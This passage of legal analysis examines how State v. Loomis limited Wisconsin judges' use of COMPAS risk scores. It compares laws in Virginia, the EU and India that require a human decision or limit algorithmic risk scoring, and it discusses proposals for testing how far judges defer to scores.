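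Before *Loomis*, in *State v. Samsa* (2015), Wisconsin's court of appeals upheld a judge who had rejected the defendant's low-risk COMPAS rating. Samsa argued that the judge should have accepted the rating, but the court said a judge may rely on some parts of an assessment and reject others. Wisconsin's courts have therefore ruled against defendants both when a judge rejected a favorable score and when, as in *Loomis*, a judge cited an unfavorable one.

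The remaining claim concerned gender, which Wisconsin judges may not use as a basis for a sentence. Both sides agreed that COMPAS took gender into account but disagreed about how. Loomis said being male raised his score. The state said COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same gender.

The difference could change a defendant's risk category. Suppose a man's raw score is higher than 75 percent of all offenders' scores but only 65 percent of men's, because men tend to score higher. He gets an 8 (high risk) when ranked against all offenders and a 7 (medium risk) when ranked against men. If the state was right, the use of gender may have helped Loomis.

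The court did not settle how COMPAS used gender. Bradley concludes in paragraph 86 that using gender makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender. The second reason is less convincing, because if gender raised the score and Horne relied on the score, gender affected the sentence whether or not he thought about it. Loomis could not prove this effect because he could not see the formula.

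### The rules for judges

Bradley sets out what judges may do with a COMPAS score, and what they may not.

| Use of the score | Allowed? | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting a low-risk offender from prison | Yes, as one factor | 88, 89 |
| Assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely and effectively in the community | Yes, but not as the determinative factor | 88, 90, 98 |
| Setting conditions of probation or supervision, and responding to violations | Yes, as one factor | 88, 91 |
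| Determining whether an offender goes to prison | No | 98 |
| Determining the severity of the sentence | No | 98 |

Under paragraph 99, the judge must also explain which factors other than COMPAS independently support the sentence. Paragraph 100 requires every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment to list the limits on its use. The report should also give five cautions:

- The company treats COMPAS as proprietary, and this has prevented disclosure of how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
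- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such instruments need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
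- The developers intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The list of cautions is meant to change with the evidence. Bradley writes that if someone validates COMPAS in Wisconsin, the report should either drop the caution that this has not been done or explain the results.

*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by Northpointe's successor company equivant, emphasized that the state could keep using COMPAS "to aid judges with sentencing decisions". The Wisconsin State Public Defender was less enthusiastic. Its *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* began by noting that the developer says he did not design the tool for sentencing.

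### Considering a score and relying on it

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that Bradley used "consider" and "rely" as if they meant the same thing. In a separate opinion (paragraphs 123 to 129), she quotes a dictionary to show that considering something means observing, contemplating or weighing it, while relying on it means depending on it or placing full confidence in it. She wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but violates due process by relying on it for the sentence.

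This distinction is hard to apply because a judge can weigh a score as one factor among several and still reach a result that depends on it. Suppose two judges each rule out probation when the reasons against it total at least 10 points.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the crime | 6 | 5 |
| Criminal history | 5 | 4 |
| High risk score | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 11 |
| Total without the score | 11 | 9 |
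| Decision without the score | Prison | Probation |

The score made no difference to Judge A's decision. For Judge B, it was the smallest of the three factors and could never have ruled out probation by itself, but Judge B would not have imprisoned the defendant without it. Bradley does not define "determinative". Schimel and Remington read the warning in Loomis's presentence report as meaning only that the score "alone" may not decide whether to imprison someone. Judge B did nothing wrong on that reading, but violated due process if relying on a score means depending on it, as in the dictionary definition Roggensack cites.

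A third judge, Judge C, ratifies the score. Judge C sees that it is high, decides on prison immediately and thinks of the other two reasons while announcing the sentence. All three judges could give the same speech in court, citing the crime, the record and the score. Real judges don't assign points like this, so an appeal court has only the speech to work from.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined Bradley's opinion but wrote separately that she would also have required judges to discuss on the record the instrument's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the individual sentence (paragraphs 130 to 151). She admitted that the justices had trouble understanding COMPAS. At oral argument they repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Abrahamson had objected when the court refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief explaining it, and she called the refusal a mistake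 because "the court needed all the help it could get".

Abrahamson's rule would give an appeal court more to read, but how much it would help depends on what judges wrote. A judge could write one paragraph on the general strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS and reuse it for every defendant. An explanation of why the score does or does not fit a particular defendant would be harder to reuse. A judge might note, for example, that a high violence score comes mainly from youth and unemployment, but could only guess at this because COMPAS's weights are secret.

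### Whether the sentence would have been the same

Bradley concludes in paragraph 105 that Horne gave COMPAS "little or no weight". She relies in large part on his later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. She also points to the transcript, in which he discussed the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and character, and the need to protect the public.

Others read the same transcript differently. According to Rosenberg, the court of appeals said that Horne had relied on COMPAS as a factor. Schimel and Remington, defending the sentence for the state, agreed that he "did rely on COMPAS" but argued that he was entitled to. The supreme court was more confident than the state's lawyers that the score had hardly mattered.

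Rosenberg also cited an earlier Wisconsin ruling, *State v. Travis* (2013), which held that a judge's later denial of having relied on inaccurate information does not settle whether the judge relied on it. Under *Travis*, the test is whether the judge gave the information explicit attention, so that it formed part of the basis for the sentence. Horne had named the score in the same sentence in which he ruled out probation. But *Travis* is about inaccurate information, and Loomis had not shown that his scores were wrong. Since the court allowed judges to consider a score, explicit attention to it was not an error. The remaining question was how much the score had affected Horne's decision, and the justices had little evidence of that except his word.

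Horne may well have been right that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He believed Loomis had taken part in a shooting that could have killed someone, and Loomis had a long record and had committed the new crimes while on supervision. Those facts could easily rule out probation. In Dane County, showing commissioners the PSA changed only a small share of bail decisions. If sentencing works similarly, a judge who says "I would have done the same" is probably correct in most cases.

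Nobody can check a judge's claim that he would have given a particular defendant the same sentence without the score. Horne had to imagine reading the same file without the score, 17 months later, while deciding whether his own sentence should stand. A research trial can compare hundreds of decisions made with and without a score, but Eric Loomis was sentenced only once. If an appeal court accepts every such claim, it will also accept the mistaken ones.

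The duty to state independent supporting factors requires the judge to find reasons beyond the score, but a judge who simply accepted the score can nearly always point to the defendant's criminal record. Bradley notes in paragraph 54 that COMPAS risk scores are based largely on criminal history. People with high scores therefore tend to have long records. Abrahamson cites a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. Horne could see all four without COMPAS. When he said that COMPAS corroborated his view of Loomis's history, he was partly counting that history twice.

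A sentence is even safer from appeal if the judge never mentions the score. The defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, which is very hard if the transcript doesn't mention it. Loomis's lawyer acknowledged at oral argument that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had made no reference to COMPAS. Loomis had grounds for an appeal because Horne said he had looked at the score, and would have had none if Horne had approved it privately.

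The usual reply is that appeal courts face the same limit whenever they review judicial discretion. A defendant's expression or a victim's tears may also influence a judge, and no appeal court can measure that influence either. Wisconsin's courts ask whether the judge explained the sentence using relevant facts and lawful reasons, and they presume that the sentence was reasonable. Giving reasons cannot prove how the judge thought, but it still has some value, because a judge who has to name supporting facts may notice that there aren't any. Schimel and Remington add that courts have long accepted psychiatrists' predictions of dangerousness, although nobody knows exactly how much weight a psychiatrist gives each fact.

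This is a good defense of the court's method, but a score still differs from other evidence. A lawyer can ask a psychiatrist which facts mattered and what would have changed the prediction. Rosenberg points to Wisconsin commitment cases in which the state's experts had used risk instruments and the defense could cross-examine those experts. Nobody who could explain Loomis's score testified at his sentencing. A score is also much easier to withhold from a judge than a defendant's expression is. A court could require judges to write down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS report. An appeal court could then compare the provisional and final sentences to see whether the sentence had changed, though not whether the change was wise.

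Appeals and post-conviction hearings work much better for factual mistakes, as another of Loomis's cases shows. On the same day in 2013, Horne also sentenced him for selling prescription pills, believing that the sale had led to someone's death. According to Rosenberg, the state later conceded that this belief was wrong, both sides proposed a shorter sentence, and Horne agreed to it. The lawyers could check the judge's statement against the facts, but they had no similar way to check how much weight he gave COMPAS.

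### Where permitted uses meet prohibited ones

A judge may use the score to help assess whether a defendant can be supervised safely in the community, but not to determine whether he goes to prison. When the only realistic choices are probation and prison, a defendant who can't be supervised safely goes to prison. Horne's statement about ruling out probation therefore fits both the permitted use and the prohibited one.

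The state's reading removes the contradiction by taking "determine" to mean "decide alone". A judge may then let the score contribute to a prison sentence as long as other reasons contribute too. But this reading makes the ban on using scores to determine imprisonment redundant, because the rule against determinative factors already covers it.

Another way to reconcile the rules is to let judges use a score only as a reason to keep someone out of prison. This fits the permission to divert low-risk offenders and would place a real limit on judges. It does not fit the outcome of the case, since the court upheld a sentence in which the judge had cited a high score as a reason against probation. It would also be hard to enforce. Virginia's diversion recommendation was supposed to be used only for leniency, but defendants who missed the cutoff still received harsher sentences.

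The rules are easier to follow when the judge has already decided on probation. COMPAS can then inform how often the person must report, whether to order drug tests and what treatment to offer, which is close to what its developers intended. This fits paragraphs 96 and 97, where Bradley treats a risk score as a poor guide to the length of a sentence because a sentence is also meant to punish and deter.

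### Whether written warnings help

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis*, argues that the required cautions are unlikely to make judges more skeptical in a useful way. Judges learn that studies have "raised questions" about race, but not which studies or how serious the questions are. The ProPublica dispute, for example, was about error rates that differed by a factor of two. A judge who reads the caution cannot tell whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or ignore it, and cannot find out because the formula is secret. The comment also notes that a judge could discount the scores too much and overlook people who are low risk.

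The comment also makes the psychological argument that people tend to give numbers from experts more weight than other evidence, and it notes that legislatures and professional bodies encourage judges to use these instruments. People also tend to "anchor", meaning their later estimates shift toward a number they have seen, even when they know it is weak. The comment therefore prefers stricter measures, such as excluding instruments with secret methods or limiting their use until researchers have studied them more.

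It bases this on general research about anchoring and algorithmic advice, not on a test of Wisconsin's cautions. Its claim that people rarely defy algorithms fits poorly with how judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania treated their risk assessment instruments. The doubt that judges can use the cautions is better supported, since judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study ignored extra information about the PSA even after training.

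Loomis's case is a small piece of evidence about warnings. His presentence report already included a warning that scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison. In paragraph 104, Bradley takes this as proof that Horne knew the scores' limits. But according to Rosenberg, Horne said at a hearing in July 2014 that judges "consistently get training to make decisions about prison incarceration versus community supervision" with COMPAS. Bradley does not mention that remark. If Horne described the training accurately, it roughly contradicted the warning in the report, and he followed the training at the sentencing.

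The state's lawyers disputed that any such conflict existed. Schimel and Remington wrote that they had consulted COMPAS trainers and found no training materials that advised against using it at sentencing, while Thompson had testified that the Department of Corrections' manuals did advise against it. Consistent training might resolve this disagreement, but a sixth caution would not have.

Courts could test the cautions by randomly leaving them out of some presentence reports, as Dane County did with the PSA printout. If the cautions work, the difference in sentences between high- and low-scoring defendants should be smaller when the report includes the cautions.

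### Other state courts

Indiana's supreme court had reached a similar conclusion six years earlier in *Malenchik v. State* (2010), a case about two other risk instruments. It decided the case under state law rather than the federal guarantee of due process. According to Wall and colleagues, the court allowed the scores because they only supplemented other evidence that independently supported the sentence. Defendants may offer contrary evidence or argue that an assessment is not useful in their case.

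Indiana's judges may not treat a score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, or use it to determine the gross length of a sentence, but they may use it to decide how the person serves that sentence. A score can therefore still affect time in prison, though the rule sounds clearer than Wisconsin's. According to a passage quoted by Schimel and Remington, a judge may consider the score when deciding whether to suspend all or part of a sentence. If two people each receive ten years and the judge suspends six for the one with the low score, that person faces four years in prison instead of ten, although both sentences have the same gross length.

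The Indiana court was more enthusiastic about risk instruments than Wisconsin's. It thought they could help judges weigh factors they were already legally required to consider, such as a defendant's record and likely response to probation. Bradley quotes this with approval, then adds the limits and cautions. She also cites *State v. Rogers*, an unpublished 2015 West Virginia decision, for the view that probation officers must do the assessments but judges may decide whether to use them at sentencing. Judges in all three states may therefore use or ignore the score.

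### The US Supreme Court declines the case

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to review the ruling. The justices ordered Wisconsin to respond, which happens in perhaps 2 or 3 percent of cases, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS asks U.S. Solicitor General* (2017). In March 2017 they also asked for the federal government's opinion, which is even rarer.

Wall and colleagues advised against review. They agreed that risk scores at sentencing raised new constitutional questions, but thought this was a poor case for answering them. Nobody had established how COMPAS used gender, and Loomis had conceded in Wisconsin that racial discrimination was not at issue. Because Horne said the sentence would have been the same anyway, Loomis would probably gain nothing by winning. At the time, they knew of no other state supreme court or federal appeals court that had ruled on the due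 process questions in his petition. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 26, 2017, which does not mean that the justices agreed with Wisconsin.

Horne's unverifiable statement had therefore helped to decide the case twice. Wisconsin's court relied on it to find that the score was not determinative, and the federal government relied on it to argue that answering the constitutional question would make no difference. A judge in any later case can make the same statement, so a defendant who wants a higher court to rule on risk scores may need a judge who admits that the score changed the sentence.

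Wall and colleagues thought the Wisconsin court had decided the secrecy question correctly, given how narrowly it allowed judges to use the scores. They noted that federal probation officers may give the judge a confidential sentencing recommendation, as long as the defendant can see the facts behind it. But they acknowledged that an undisclosed formula could keep a defendant from effectively challenging scoring errors or a flawed method, and that other states had avoided this problem by using public instruments.

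They also named situations in which a secret formula might violate due process. One is when the defendant cannot see the facts that went into the score. Another is when the score feeds into a sentencing matrix or sets a presumptive prison term, so that the judge needs a reason to depart from the result. Neither was true of COMPAS in Wisconsin. Horne had contrasted his use of COMPAS with bail decisions, where a risk assessment may carry substantial weight. *Loomis* therefore gives only weak support to pretrial systems that attach a recommendation to every score, although the PSA avoids the secrecy problem by publishing its weights.

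## Laws that require a human decision and whether they secure one

*Loomis* limited how Wisconsin judges may use risk scores, but a defendant can hardly ever prove that a judge has exceeded the limit. Legislatures and court administrators elsewhere have tried other rules. Some ban decisions based only on a score, and some require a human to decide. Others give defendants a right to challenge the tool, open its workings to inspection, or require judges to give written reasons. These rules differ widely in what a defendant must prove to show a breach.

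### Virginia's human decision-maker

In January 2025 Cliff Hayes, a member of Virginia's House of Delegates, introduced a bill on AI tools in criminal justice. He said it would prevent over-reliance on them and keep human judgment central, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The original text of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) required a written record of each recommendation and the rationale for accepting, modifying or rejecting it, so a judge would have had to explain even a decision to follow the recommendation. But the bill also defined human oversight as a process in which a qualified person "reviews and approves" the output, which could describe merely ratifying it.

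Legislators dropped the written rationale and passed a version, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), that instead prohibited decisions based solely on an AI tool's recommendation. Governor Glenn Youngkin then returned the bill with amendments, as The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) reports. According to a note from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, his amendments added language about a human decision-maker and removed a requirement. The final text, the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), does not include the ban on sole reliance.

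| Version | Main rule | What a defendant would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced in January 2025 | The record must include the recommendation and the rationale for accepting, modifying or rejecting it | The recommendation or the rationale is missing |
| Passed by the legislature | The recommendation may not be the sole basis for the decision | Nothing else contributed to the decision |
| In force since July 1, 2025 | The responsible official must decide, with a human involved | Someone else decided, or no human was involved |

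A judge can comply with the current law while signing every recommendation unread. The ban on relying solely on the score would have been only slightly harder to satisfy, because a judge who sees both the charge and the score can always say that the charge mattered too. The original bill was the only version that a defendant could have enforced using the case file alone, although a judge could have complied with it by inserting standard wording.

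The law applies to any algorithm that analyzes data and generates predictions or recommendations, so it probably covers the state's old sentencing worksheet as well as newer software. It also allows any challenge "permitted by law" to the use of a recommendation. That phrase creates no new ground for a challenge, so a defendant still needs another one, such as a record that includes another person's conviction or a violation of due process.

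### Reasons and disclosure in bail laws

Some bail statutes require judges to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation on release conditions. New Jersey's Criminal Justice Reform Act, in force since 2017, requires the judge to explain the departure in the release order. Kentucky's 2011 law also required a reason, though "flight risk" was enough. Anyone can check compliance by comparing the order with the recommendation and looking for an explanation. But a judge who accepts the recommendation doesn't have to explain why.

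A 2019 Idaho statute opens the records used to build and validate a pretrial risk instrument to public inspection and lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores. It also bars anyone from claiming a trade secret to keep such material from a party in a criminal case. To prove a breach, a defendant only has to show that someone withheld a document.

If Wisconsin had had a similar disclosure law for sentencing, Eric Loomis could have found out how COMPAS used his gender, but not how much weight the judge gave the score. Disclosure lets a defendant catch a mistake in the instrument or an input, which gives a lawyer something specific to argue at a hearing. But a judge can ignore that argument and approve the recommendation without breaking a disclosure law.

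### When a score counts as the decision

The best-known ban on automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Under a literal reading, an organization could avoid the ban by having someone approve each automated result without reviewing it.

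The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made that harder in a credit case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had sent a lender negative information about a woman, who then failed to get a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, like the maker of COMPAS, kept the weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

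Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are serious enough. Software at SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced the score, so the main dispute was whether a score can be a decision at all. The CJEU held that it can if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score was insufficient. The score therefore played a determining role, and producing it was itself a decision.

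The CJEU worried that the opposite answer would let companies avoid the law by dividing the work. The agency would say it had only prepared a number, and the bank would make the decision but be unable to explain the number, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates it. The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person explicitly consents to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Those safeguards must include the right to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision.

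Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the result depended on the German court's factual finding. To win under this test, a challenger has to prove how recipients of the score generally behave. This is far more practical than proving what one judge was thinking, because it calls for evidence from many cases. But choosing the right evidence is difficult, because a high rate of agreement with the score can suggest heavy reliance on it where there is little, as results from three American courts show. The table covers the outcome that is worse for the defendant because the SCHUFA finding was about refusals.

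| Court | Unfavorable result from the instrument | How often the judge's decision matched | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | Recommendation to detain | 46% | Release was nearly 14 points less likely at the cutoff |
| Dane County | Recommendation of cash bail | 52% | Showing the PSA raised the use of cash bail by about 8 points |
| Virginia, 2002 to 2004 | No recommendation for diversion | 84% | Jail or prison was 6 points more likely at the cutoff |

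Virginia comes closest to "almost all cases", but its instrument had the smallest effect of the three. Most defendants without a diversion recommendation would probably have gone to jail or prison anyway. To find out whether judges draw strongly on a score, a court therefore needs to compare their decisions with decisions made without it. The CJEU accepted the German court's finding without such a comparison. That approach may be reasonable for a bank that knows little about an applicant except the score, but it would work poorly for a judge who also has a police statement and the defendant's criminal record.

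The ruling does not apply directly to criminal courts, because the GDPR excludes data that authorities process to prosecute or punish crimes. A separate EU law, Directive 2016/680, covers that processing. Its Article 11 similarly bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorizes the decisions and provides safeguards. A defendant could argue that a risk score is a decision under Article 11 for the reasons the CJEU gave in SCHUFA. The state would answer that a judge who hears both lawyers decides very differently from a bank processing loan applications.

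Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the European Commission wanted to abandon its general ban and make automated decisions easier. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise among member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks with the other EU institutions come next, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

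### The EU's rules for the tool itself

Under the EU's AI Act, any AI system meant to help a judge research facts and law or apply the law to a case is high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build such a system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act's preamble adds that a human must make the final decision.

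A regulator could prove a breach of Article 14 of the EU AI Act from the software and its documents, without studying how judges use the tool. A tool that gives the user no way to reject its output would not comply. If the tool has an override button, the developer has complied even if a judge never presses it.

These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the amendment delayed the requirements in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which include Article 14. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the new date for judicial tools is December 2, 2027. It is also debatable whether a short table of fixed points such as the PSA's would count as AI under the Act, because the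 Act's definition depends on a system's capacity to infer.

Since February 2025, a different rule in the Act has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. "Solely" describes the prediction's inputs, so a challenger would have to prove how the tool works rather than how a judge used it.

### India's draft ban on risk scores

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published as a draft in June, would prohibit AI risk scoring for any purpose in court, including bail, flight risk and the prediction of new crimes. Under Regulation 20, no authority could relax this ban. The draft would also prohibit reaching a judicial outcome through an algorithm alone, and would require a judge to independently evaluate any AI output on sentencing.

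To prove a breach of the risk-scoring ban, a defendant would only need to show that someone used an AI system to score him for a court process, whatever the judge thought of the score. But the draft defines AI as a machine-based system that infers and learns, so the ban might not cover a points table that a clerk adds up by hand. The ban on deciding through an algorithm alone has the same weakness as Virginia's abandoned wording, because a judge can nearly always cite another factor that influenced the decision.

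The remedy is also mainly administrative. Under Regulation 21, officials report a violation to a committee of judges, which can order remedies such as suspending the system. The regulation doesn't itself provide for a new bail hearing for a defendant already jailed.

In November 2026 the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft. If the Supreme Court adopts them, the chief justice of each state-level High Court will decide when they take effect there. Gujarat's High Court already has a policy that bars AI from any role in bail or sentencing, according to LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*. Officials who break it may face disciplinary proceedings, according to Scroll.in's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making*.

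A ban stops judges from ratifying scores, but they still have to predict who will come back to court. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges were worse at this than a simple points system. Judges can also ratify other people's recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but appeared to rely almost exclusively on what prosecutors recommended.

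### Whether a required human gives false assurance

Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. He cites evidence that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies assign them. The policies still reassure the public, he argues, so governments can adopt flawed tools without fixing them. When a tool causes harm, its makers and the agency that bought it can then blame the person who had the final say.

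*Loomis* shows how having a judge make the final decision can reassure a court about a risk score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a secret formula of disputed accuracy partly because the sentencing judge was free to disagree with it. Without a judge in that role, the justices would have found it much harder to avoid ruling on the science. But one case can't show that states would have dropped or improved their risk scores if they couldn't point to a human decision-maker, and nobody has tested this.

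Regulation 8 of India's draft makes an officer who decides with AI assistance solely accountable for the decision, and the officer may not use the system's opacity as an excuse. The draft makes this less unfair by restricting opaque tools and requiring officers to take reasonable care to check AI output. But an officer who had checked everything a person could check would still bear all the responsibility for an error hidden in the software.

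In American bail courts, blame often seems to shift the other way, from the judge to the tool. Albright explains the Kentucky results by arguing that a recommendation to release protects the judge from blame when a release goes wrong. Both Green and Albright can be right, because Green is concerned with who must answer for a tool's failures and Albright with who gets the bad press. Neither kind of blame does much to help a defendant whom a judge jails needlessly.

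Researchers can most directly test the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. The field evidence is against the many critics who base this claim on automation bias. Judges in Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city often departed from recommendations, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that the fading influence of Virginia's instrument should ease the fear that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves. They also describe a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

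The evidence is strong enough to rule out that a typical judge does whatever the instrument recommends, though some judges may.

Evidence that judges depart from the instrument's recommendations does not refute Green. Judges are supposed to catch the instrument's errors, and they fail when they reject a good recommendation as well as when they accept a bad one. In the mid-Atlantic city, they departed in 18 percent of cases, yet 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a laboratory experiment by Green and Yiling Chen (2019) similarly found that people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. If the public believes that a judge will correct the instrument's mistakes, frequent departures can strengthen that belief even if it is false.

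Some judges improve on the instrument, which counts against the broadest version of Green's claim. About a tenth of the mid-Atlantic judges did better than the algorithm, and Dane County's commissioners imposed less needless cash bail than the PSA would have. But any human decision-maker satisfies the laws above, whether they correct errors or add them.

Green would put most of the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the role planned for the human. The public would then review the agency's case. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Green says that a tool can meet targets for accuracy and fairness and still fail because its users misunderstand it or don't want what it provides. Pennsylvania's judges, who ignored their sentencing instrument,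 are a good example of such users.

A trial like Dane County's would supply much of the evidence Green wants. India's draft provides for a weaker kind of trial for the AI tools it permits. Officials could test a tool before adopting it, but Regulation 36 prohibits using the test results in any real decision. Such a test can show how often officials' decisions already agree with the tool, as the cases without a printout did in Dane County, but not what officials will do once they see its advice.

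### Why have a human decide if the algorithm predicts better?

Even if an algorithm predicted misconduct better than every judge, there would still be reasons to want a person to decide. A defendant can tell a judge why he missed court, and the judge can ask a question and change her mind. She has to sign the order and may have to defend it in public. A higher court can find that she misunderstood the law and make her decide again. The people who designed the formula may answer for its average results, but they don't have to explain to a particular defendant why he is in jail.

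These are reasons to require more than a judge's signature. Most defendants in Utah's trial counties and the mid-Atlantic city had a person decide their case but had no chance to be heard before the first decision. If the judge also approved the recommendation without reading it, the defendant gained little beyond having someone to hold responsible.

One objection to requiring a human decision is that a fair hearing does little to make up for a wrong result. A defendant who loses his job because a judge misread his character might have preferred a decision by formula. The law can instead let people appeal an automated decision to a human, as the safeguards in Article 22 of the GDPR do. Most people would not need to appeal, and those who did could get a hearing longer than five minutes.

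Whether a human should have to decide may depend on the outcome. Kentucky's pretrial staff release some low- and moderate-risk defendants without a judge's decision in each case, and those defendants seem to lose nothing by getting home sooner, though a victim who wanted to speak before the release loses that chance. The case for requiring a human decision is much stronger when the result is jail, and the EU directive's focus on adverse decisions roughly matches this distinction.

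### Reasons for departures or for every decision

If judges have to give reasons only when they depart from a recommendation, agreeing with it is easier. This may be why Virginia's judges follow the sentencing guidelines much more often than the diversion recommendations.

Requiring reasons for every decision removes that incentive but takes much longer. A judge who hears 40 bail cases in a shift and departs in 18 percent of them would need about 22 minutes to explain the departures, at 3 minutes each, the low end of one Virginia judge's estimate. Explaining all 40 decisions would take two hours, on top of little more than three hours of hearings. The judge would soon be pasting in stock phrases.

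A court could instead require reasons for every detention, whatever the recommendation. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges detained about 17 percent of defendants, so this would take roughly 20 minutes per shift, about the same as explaining departures. A judge could no longer avoid writing reasons by approving a recommendation to detain. She could still approve a recommendation to release without reading it, but no one would be jailed as a result. The rule would also encourage release in close cases, which some legislatures would not want.

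The content of the reasons matters too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail decisions in which a two-factor rule best predicted the choices of about three-quarters of the judges. An order that lists many considerations may therefore not accurately reflect how the judge decided. A rule could require the judge to name a fact that the instrument did not use, or to say why the score fits this defendant. An appeal court could at least check whether the fact was true.

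### The judge's view before the score

Court software could hide the score until the judge has entered a provisional decision, then store both the provisional and the final decision. This would discourage judges from simply approving the recommendation, because they would have to form some view of the case before seeing the score. Comparing the two decisions would also measure the score's influence much better than the agreement rate does. Two judges who each end up agreeing with the recommendation in 82 of 100 cases could have changed their provisional decisions at very different rates.

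| | Judge D | Judge E |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before seeing the recommendation | 80 | 60 |
| Changed to agree after seeing it | 2 | 22 |
| Final agreement | 82 | 82 |

The recommendation hardly affects Judge D's decisions but changes more than a fifth of Judge E's. Judge E may be learning from it or deferring to it. Someone would still have to read a sample of the 22 cases to tell the difference, but a chief judge would know which cases to read.

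The participants who changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases were in a laboratory, and none of the field studies above tested this procedure with judges. It could fail if a hurried judge entered the same provisional decision for everyone and waited for the score, or if a judge refused to change a first answer that now looked wrong, just to seem consistent. The procedure also takes time, and a judge who uses high scores to decide which files to read closely would lose that help at the start.

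### Scores without recommendations

If the report shows only a forecast, the judge has no recommendation to approve and has to decide how much risk justifies jail. The best evidence that leaving out the recommendation would change decisions comes from Kentucky, where adding one increased release without money bail.

Even without a recommendation, a score can influence the judge. Kentucky's judges responded to the labels "low" and "moderate" before there was any recommendation, and may have treated the labels as recommendations. If a court has reliable local data, reporting the rate at which similar defendants returned to court, without a label, would leave more of the decision to the judge.

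Removing a recommendation to release also removes the political protection it gives judges. If Albright's explanation is right, a court that removed these recommendations to make its judges more independent could also end up jailing more people. Removing only recommendations to detain would avoid that and move the court closer to the design APPR already advises.

### Feedback and published departure rates

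People seem to predict better when they learn how their predictions turned out. In one well-known experiment, untrained people did about as well as COMPAS, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute to the immediate feedback participants received. In studies without immediate feedback, people were considerably less accurate.

For judges, though, feedback could make matters worse. If a court tells a judge only about released defendants who got into trouble, she will see all her mistaken releases but none of her mistaken detentions. Mid-Atlantic judges jailed more people for several shifts after one shocking case. A fairer report would include the successes, for example that 54 of the 60 low-scoring defendants she released stayed out of trouble. It could also show how the kind of people she tends to jail fared when more lenient colleagues released them.

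If a judge learned that she was usually wrong when she departed from the algorithm's recommendations, she might start following nearly all of them. She would be ratifying the recommendations, but because she had independently, and probably correctly, judged her own skill. The law's demand for individual judgment would then conflict with the public's interest in accurate decisions.

Publishing each judge's departure rate would reveal the wide differences that RAND found between judges. But a judge can improve a published agreement rate simply by accepting the recommendations. In Virginia, departing from the guidelines is already a professional risk, because legislators consider compliance when they reappoint judges. Lenient departures would probably disappear first, since they are the ones that can attract news coverage.

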